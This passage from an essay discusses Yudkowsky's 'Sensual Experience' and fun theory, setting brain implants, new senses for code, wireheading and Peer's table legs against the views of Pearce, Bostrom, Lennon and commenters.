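Familiar movements also seem to give better results. An article from Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, describes Dennis DeGray, who typed about eight words a minute with a cursor but 18 when he imagined writing by hand. Another recent user, Casey Harrell, communicates by trying to mouth words silently, PsyPost reports. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, reports 97.5 per cent accuracy for an implant that decodes attempted speech from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. In these cases engineers did much of the adapting, by building machines that decoded movements the users already knew how to make. This supports Yudkowsky's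 view that format matters, but weakens the case for rebuilding the brain.

### Feeling the new limb

Ray's answer supports the hope that control of a new limb could become effortless, but not the hope that the limb would be vivid. A healthy person who raises a finger hardly notices giving the command, but feels the finger through its skin and joints. Ray could see his cursor move and hear his neurons firing through a loudspeaker, but he got no touch or sense of position from the cursor. Yudkowsky asks for new senses as well as new limbs, so Ray's answer doesn't contradict him, but it suggests that the senses would have to supply nearly all the vividness.

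Researchers have since produced sensations by stimulating the brain directly. *Regaining the senses of touch and movement* (De Lafuente, 2018) describes how Salas and colleagues electrically stimulated the cortex of a patient with tetraplegia, making the patient feel pressure on the skin and movement of the arm. The sensations seemed natural to the patient.

Nathan Copeland, whose implant also gives him sensations, told MIT Technology Review that he feels them at the base of his fingers, near his palm or at a knuckle. Pressure and tapping are close to what he would have felt before the accident that paralysed him. The tingles are harder to compare with anything he felt then, but they have become "second nature". They are the nearest thing in these experiments to a new sensation, and it is encouraging that he got used to them. But he still feels them in his hand, so they have extended his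 sense of touch without giving him another sense. A sense for code would need to convey thousands of related features at once, probably with new brain areas to interpret them. A few tingles in the fingers are very weak evidence that this could work.

### Which to change first

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky favours changing the surroundings before changing the brain, a rule he takes from another essay in the sequence, "Changing Emotions". He adds that people should prefer small changes to the mind over big ones, and warns that imagining large changes means "outrunning your own imagination". A new sense with its own brain areas would be a very large change. By this rule it should come after better tools and notations, and after whatever people can do with the brains they have. One commenter on *Sensual Experience* recalled an anecdote about the physicist Richard Feynman, who followed complicated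 mathematical ideas by imagining a shape and adding a tail or other appendage for each new condition. He could then see at once if something didn't fit. Feynman may have had a slight version of the sense Yudkowsky wants, without surgery.

Present-day implants show why the rule is sensible. In *Thought-activated computing* (Witt and Durkin, 1998), Kennedy said he saw no justification for putting his device into healthy people, since it meant opening the skull. He asked why anyone would control a computer from the brain if they could do it by moving their fingers. A few years later, Creative Loafing reported that one patient's incision hadn't closed after three months, so the electrodes would have to be taken out and put in again. A change to the surroundings, such as a company's obstacle course, is easier to undo.

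The capable mind that Yudkowsky supposes would remove the surgical risk, but people who have never had a sense for code still couldn't easily judge whether they would want to live with one. The rule also doesn't specify when changes to the surroundings have had a fair trial, so enthusiasts for visual programming can always hope that the next notation will succeed.

The proposal baffled one commenter, who asked, "Change your brain so that you like programming more? Huh?" The commenter joked that a programmer whose most sensual experience was programming would write computer games about programming computer games. The question conflates changing how people feel about a task with changing what they perceive while doing it. Yudkowsky had imagined the first, simpler change in 2002, when he wrote that people who could modify their own source code would turn down their boredom at tax time. A sense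 for code would change what a programmer perceives, and it would also be useful because it would reveal mistakes.

A codic cortex could be useful enough to remove some of the triumph Yudkowsky describes in programming, a difficulty he doesn't discuss. That triumph comes from finally spotting the problem, and a programmer with a codic cortex would spot many problems at a glance. To feel the same triumph, they would need to write programs so hard that even the new sense didn't reveal what was wrong. Such programs probably exist, just as tennis is hard even for people who can see the ball clearly. But if the pleasure comes from finding what isn't obvious, part of it will always depend on the slow, abstract reasoning that Yudkowsky hoped to make more vivid.

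## Which pleasures to keep

Anyone who could add new senses would also have to decide what to do with the old ones. Yudkowsky had considered taste in his 2002 essay *Singularity Fun Theory*, six years before "Sensual Experience". Newcomers to the idea of uploading (copying a mind into a computer) often asked him whether they would lose their bodies and the pleasures of eating.

Yudkowsky ranks the possible answers by how enlightened he finds them. The simplest is to build a virtual world and eat a million bags of potato chips there without gaining weight, which he calls "very philosophically unenlightened". Trying every good meal that could exist is only slightly better, because a mind with unlimited time would eventually exhaust even the huge number of combinations of tastes, smells and textures, which he calls Food Space. A bolder answer is to attach the drive to eat to a new, nonhuman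 sense, but that sense would become boring just as fast if it were no more complex than taste. The answer he ranks last is to switch on the feeling of good taste with nothing to taste, or to stimulate pleasure directly.

People would eventually run out of new foods to try, and eating no longer involves any real accomplishment. People once had to hunt or gather their food, and the closest they come now is working extra hours to pay for a fancy dinner. Yudkowsky suspects that people don't tire of eating because they pay it little attention, and because evolution made them unusually tolerant of repeating something they had to do every day. If he is right, eating could stay enjoyable even after the new foods ran out, so his objection must be that people ought to want something better.

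Yudkowsky proposes keeping the emotional drives and attaching them to an endless supply of new problems. Solving a Rubik's Cube is a deep problem the first time but much less fun the second, so the problems have to keep changing. The emotions should reward progress on the parts of a problem as well as the final answer. His model for this is eating, where the pleasure is spread over tasting, smelling, chewing and swallowing instead of arriving in a single burst proportional to the calories.

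At the start of the essay, Yudkowsky offers emotional involvement in new problems as one sufficient kind of fun and allows that there may be others. Later he calls it "necessary and sufficient" for an inexhaustible and acceptable source of fun, which would rule out dinner as such a source. If it is only sufficient, an uploaded mind could enjoy both its problems and its dinner for ever. His argument shows at most that it is sufficient, because one example of endless fun can't show that there are no others.

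### Potato chips and table legs

In *Sensual Experience*, Yudkowsky returns to potato chips as his example of a worthless task that a vivid sense makes absorbing. He guesses that some people have eaten 162,329 potato chips in their lives, which is only about seven a day for sixty years. He thinks eating them involves even less novelty and challenge than carving the same number of table legs.

The table legs come from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which Yudkowsky had quoted the day before in *Complex Novelty*. Egan's character Peer, a human mind running on a computer, has filled a warehouse with 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. A program called his exoself gives him a new passion at random intervals. Before woodwork, he had proved new results in group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for 67 years. Yudkowsky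 finds the passage "utterly horrifying". Peer learns nothing from the last leg that he hadn't learned from the others, and Yudkowsky thinks a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time".

Only the chips show the danger of vivid senses. The person eating them has ordinary desires and keeps eating because of the taste. Peer became absorbed in table legs because he had changed what he cared about, and he didn't need a new sense for wood.

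One commenter replied that a chip takes far less time and mental energy than a table leg, so the total amount of mindless repetition is much smaller. At five seconds each, 162,329 chips would take about nine days of a person's life, while the same number of table legs, at an hour each, would take more than eighteen years of work without sleep. People also eat chips while talking or watching a film. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a single chip offers less than a single table leg, the chips leave much more time for everything else. His warning is more serious for something like a sense for code, which a programmer might use all day.

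Readers of "Complex Novelty" also defended Peer. One pointed out that his exoself chose his tasks at random, so the table legs needn't mean he had run out of better things to do. Another asked whether Yudkowsky wouldn't carve even four legs to make a table, and wanted more respect for the pleasure of doing things that teach nobody anything.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) also defends repetition in *Deep Utopia*, his book about what people would live for if human effort had no practical use. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, Bostrom grants that a few decades of study might use up what a person finds interesting in Shakespeare, but he thinks the enjoyment of a cup of tea is "quite renewable". He suggests that the 162,330th cup, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's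 total, probably on purpose. Tea is a good counterexample because it doesn't have to be interesting, and few people would think someone's life had gone wrong because they still liked tea.

### Two reasons for keeping the old senses

Yudkowsky thinks there is a lot to be said for "grandfathering in" the senses people started with. The phrase usually means letting something continue under new rules that might not have allowed it. It fits his two reasons, which are both about what people might lose by giving up a sense they already have.

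The first reason is memory. Someone who could no longer taste anything might still remember that their grandmother made soup, but not what the soup was like. This is a good reason for people with such memories to keep their sense of taste, but not for building taste into a new mind that has never eaten. It also doesn't require anyone to keep their cravings, since a person who stopped wanting potato chips could still remember how they tasted.

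The second reason is the danger of wireheading, which makes Yudkowsky wary of anything that would simplify a mind's goals. Removing taste would remove a whole category of things a person wants, and might make the next removal seem easier to justify. But he gives no way to tell a harmless simplification from a dangerous one. Losing the urge to finish the bag would also simplify a person's goals, and it would be strange to refuse that on principle.

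Yudkowsky was less cautious in 2002, when he wrote that there was no point in being "too faithful to the human mode of existence". Even in 2008 he thinks the present senses are "wildly unbalanced" and remarks that nobody designed them for eudaimonia, or flourishing. This criticism is consistent with his caution, because his reasons for caution count against removing senses, and the imbalance he describes is mostly a lack of variety. Adding variety would make a person's goals more complicated without changing their memories.

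### Taste and sex

Yudkowsky's example of the imbalance is sex. A sex organ has thousands of densely packed nerves, he writes, which make its signal strong, but the signal is less complicated than the one from the taste buds. A strong signal, like a siren's, is hard to ignore, but without variety it gives someone nothing new to notice the next time. Yudkowsky thinks it odd that one of the most interesting parts of human life should have so little variety, when even a novice cook can produce a wide range of tastes.

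But he attributes too much of the variety in food to the tongue. One commenter pointed out that much of it comes from smell, which is why food tastes different to someone with a cold. The tongue distinguishes only a handful of basic tastes, while the nose, according to *Properties of Sensory Channels*, has receptors tuned to different molecules. Smell also ranked far above taste in the 1980s estimate of sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky had been more careful in 2002, when he counted smell and texture as part of Food Space.

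Once the nose is included, Yudkowsky is comparing the experience of a whole meal with the signal from a single organ. Another commenter laughed at this and said that touch, taste, smell, sight and hearing all play a part in good sex. Yudkowsky answered that this was why he had specified the signal from the sex organs, and he agreed that the whole experience could be more complicated. He still thought sexual variety was much harder to create than "sprinkling cinnamon on an apple". As evidence, he cited the effort long-term couples make to avoid boredom and the sex tips Cosmopolitan has to print every month.

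A later commenter thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood why couples get bored. Citing a 2004 work by Buss, the commenter argued that evolution shaped people to change partners fairly often, and that the same position feels far better with someone new than any position does after years with the same person. The commenter concluded that an activity's complexity doesn't determine how fun it is, adding that spotting underage drinkers is easier and more fun for people than solving an equally complex puzzle in abstract symbols. If fun depends on what mattered to our ancestors, a simple activity could be as much fun as a complicated one.

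The claim about partners is too sweeping. One woman in the discussion preferred sex when it wasn't new, because attachment made it better, and another reader blamed boredom on choosing the wrong partner or communicating badly. Novelty and complexity are also hard to separate, because a new partner is a whole unfamiliar person. A Less Wrong user made a similar point in *Rough and Smooth*, an April 2026 post that links to Yudkowsky's essay. The user calls an experience rough if it contains information on many levels and smooth if it contains information on only one, and lists sex with someone for the first time as rougher than sex with them for the hundredth.

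A better test came from a commenter who wondered about flipping the switch in the brain that normally flips only with a new partner. If that worked, a couple could feel the excitement of novelty with nothing new to discover, and fun would not depend on complexity. But Yudkowsky's own example of the potato chip shows that people can enjoy something with almost no complexity. He can therefore accept that enjoyment doesn't depend on complexity and still hold that complicated pleasures are more worth having. But he lacks an argument for this that would persuade a couple who could flip the switch.

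### Engineered bliss

David Pearce, the British philosopher whom the commenter named as an ally, would use the switch more widely. He has argued since 1995 that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *David Pearce*, he wants minds to run on "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would still feel better when things went well than when they went badly, so their feelings could guide them, but even the low points would be pleasant. For example, a programmer might feel happy when a program crashed and overjoyed when it ran.

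Pearce contrasts his project with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss", so he isn't proposing wireheading. He stresses that it is compatible with many different values. People could keep programming, riding motorcycles and eating potato chips.

Pearce differs from Yudkowsky over what makes an experience worthwhile. On his website HedWeb, he wrote in 2025 that "any meaning still derives from hedonic tone", which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. On this view, a new sense for code would be worth having only if it made someone's life more pleasant, and it might be simpler to make ordinary programming feel wonderful. Peer would also have no reason to regret carving table legs, provided he enjoyed it as much as his operas. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's horror at Peer will see this implication as a reason to reject the theory. Pearce thinks evolution has given people the illusion that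 they have risen above pleasure and pain, and he could explain their horror the same way.

Pearce would also make the changes in a different order. In a podcast listed on HedWeb (2026), he advised against exploring psychedelic experience "until we've sorted out our reward circuitry". Yudkowsky, who fears wireheading, would rather begin with richer things to perceive. Pearce's order is safer, because an unfamiliar sense might turn out to be horrible. But that safety doesn't help if people who already feel wonderful about everything see no need for new senses.

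### Bostrom's experience texture

According to The Independent, Bostrom sets out "five rings of defence" against a sense of futility in a world without problems. One is pleasure, and another is what he calls experience texture, meaning how rich and interesting an experience is apart from how good it feels. A life of uniform bliss would have pleasure but lack this texture.

Experience texture is close to what Yudkowsky means by sensual experience, but it doesn't have to come through the senses. The Independent's examples are a greater appreciation of natural beauty and of quantum physics. Alexander describes people acquiring the refinement of a great literary critic, and some then being able to appreciate art far beyond Shakespeare. By this standard, a programmer could make programming a richer experience by learning to see more in it, without any new notation or limb.

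Bostrom isn't sure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of interesting art. If they did, he suggests, they could adjust their standards a little so that finer differences interested them. Such a change is uncomfortably close to what Peer does. A connoisseur who learns to notice small differences is still responding to something in the work, but after enough adjustments a person might find even the grain of the 162,329th table leg fascinating.

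Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds another gap: Bostrom suggests that rich experience might make up for a loss of meaning in a world that no longer needs human effort, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that programming deserves to be more vivid, but he doesn't say how much triumph or usefulness a programmer should give up for sensations such as wind on their face.

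*Rough and Smooth* helps distinguish texture from sensation. Reading a book is no more sensual than reading a review of it, but the review leaves out the author's odd choices of words. A phone app that identifies a bird gives only the species, while someone who watches the bird also learns what it is doing. Texture explains better than bandwidth why a novel or a pen-and-paper game can be so absorbing. The user isn't sure that rough experiences are good in themselves, though, and mentions that their own closest experience to wireheading was rough. So texture can't be relied on to prevent wireheading.

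### A mind with only thoughts

Philosophers have long argued that thinking gives people something the senses can't. John Stuart Mill held that happiness consists of pleasure, and critics called this a doctrine fit for swine. He answered that the pleasures of the intellect are worth more than those of sensation, and that pigs can't have them. Mill would probably have found it odd to think less of programming because programmers don't feel the wind as they work.

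Lennon, in *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, tests the idea by imagining a dinner guest who loses all conscious experience of thinking halfway through the meal. The guest can still taste the wine and see the room, and behaves exactly as before, but no longer experiences understanding the conversation or getting the jokes. Lennon calls such a person a cognitive zombie. The guest seems much worse off, though not as badly off as someone with no experience at all, since the wine still tastes good.

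Lennon denies that conscious thought is good in itself. He imagines someone in a coma whose only experience is random numerals running through their head. This person neither likes nor wants the numerals, and doesn't seem to benefit from them. Some thoughts also make life worse. Patients with chronic pain who had lobotomies often said they still felt the pain but no longer worried about it, and they seemed better off without the worry.

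Lennon's own explanation is that thinking widens the range of things a person can want or enjoy. A person has to understand a friend's success, an elegant proof or a good joke to take pleasure in it. He doesn't rank these pleasures above bodily ones, and accepts that a massage may do someone more good than understanding a dumb joke.

The same reasoning applies to the senses, although Lennon doesn't extend it to them. Suppose the guest at the dinner party could no longer taste the wine or see the room but could still follow the conversation. They would have a narrower range of things to enjoy, and would know what they were missing. A new sense for code would widen that range, which is a better argument for it than any Yudkowsky gives. But a wider range only makes new pleasures possible, and it also brings new things to dislike.

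A mind that never had senses is harder to judge. If it had desires and could enjoy its thoughts, it might have proofs, jokes and friends, and it wouldn't miss wine. Lennon reports that the philosopher David Chalmers thinks even a being that felt no pleasure or pain could have a life worth living if it had a rich stream of conscious thought. Lennon's case of the numerals suggests that thoughts are not enough unless something matters to the thinker.

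Such a mind might still lack some thoughts. In Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", quoted in *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, a being from the future writes that some ideas can be formed "only on top of such a wide experience base", one that includes paintings, leaves, rivers and chance encounters as well as books and scientific data. Philosophers disagree about whether conscious thought can exist without any images or inner speech. Lennon assumes that it can. If he is wrong, a mind with no sensory experience, not even imagined, would have no conscious thoughts to enjoy.
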